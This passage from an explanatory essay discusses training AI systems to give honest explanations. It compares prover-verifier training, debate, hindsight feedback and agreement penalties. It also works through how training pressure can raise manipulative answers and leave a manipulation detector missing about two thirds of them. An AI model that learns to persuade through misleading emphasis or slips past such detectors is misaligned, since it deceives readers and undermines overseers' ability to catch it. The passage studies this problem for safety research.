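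To keep the gain, the developer would have to penalise persuasion only when it misled the reader. Penalising every answer that was both convincing and wrong would require knowing the correct answer to every training question, and a developer who knew that could reward correctness directly. The developer could instead penalise manipulative methods, but as with the explainer's reports, a program can detect missing experiments much more easily than misleading emphasis.

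A detector that misses a few cases may also fail under strong pressure. Suppose 10 per cent of the base policy's answers are manipulative, manipulation earns 1 extra point, and the pressure is 3. Without a penalty, training raises the share of manipulative answers to 69 per cent. Now suppose a detector catches nine in ten manipulative answers, and a 1-point penalty cancels the extra reward for those it catches. The share still rises to 24 per cent, and the detector now misses about two thirds of the manipulative answers. The penalty helps considerably, but it also makes the detector a worse guide to how much manipulation remains.

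### Which methods need known answers

The table compares what a developer must know during training. Researchers can use known answers to test any of the methods afterwards.

| Method | What earns reward | Knowledge needed in training | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training | A correct solution that a small verifier accepts | The answer to every training problem | Faster and more accurate checking of school mathematics |
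| Debate | Winning the judge's verdict against an opponent | No answers, but a judge who can use the arguments | Better verdicts than with one adviser, though people have not yet judged the models trained against a critic |
| Hindsight feedback | A good rating after the outcome | A real outcome or a reliable simulation | Better purchases and less regret |
| Agreement penalty | Approval minus a penalty for endorsing a false belief | Which user beliefs are false and which answers endorse them | None for the minimal penalty |

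Debate requires the least knowledge from the developer, so it is the most natural candidate for open research questions. It is also the method most likely to train persuasion. There is better evidence that prover-verifier training makes solutions easier for people to check, but it requires answers that researchers working on an open question don't have.

A developer might train on answered questions and hope that the habit carries over. Liang and colleagues have some evidence that both good and bad habits can spread beyond the original task. They trained a Llama model only on shopping conversations, then tested it on unrelated questions designed to expose invented facts. Hindsight feedback raised its score on one question-answering test from 0.41 to 0.52, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.38.

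These questions still have known answers, and the researchers measured what the model claimed, not whether readers could judge it. To test a research assistant, a laboratory could train it on several fields and hold back another whose answers had only recently become known. Scientists who hadn't seen those answers would then judge the assistant's reports, with and without a critic. If they accepted more true conclusions than before the training, and no more false ones, the laboratory would have some reason to expect the explanations to help on open questions.
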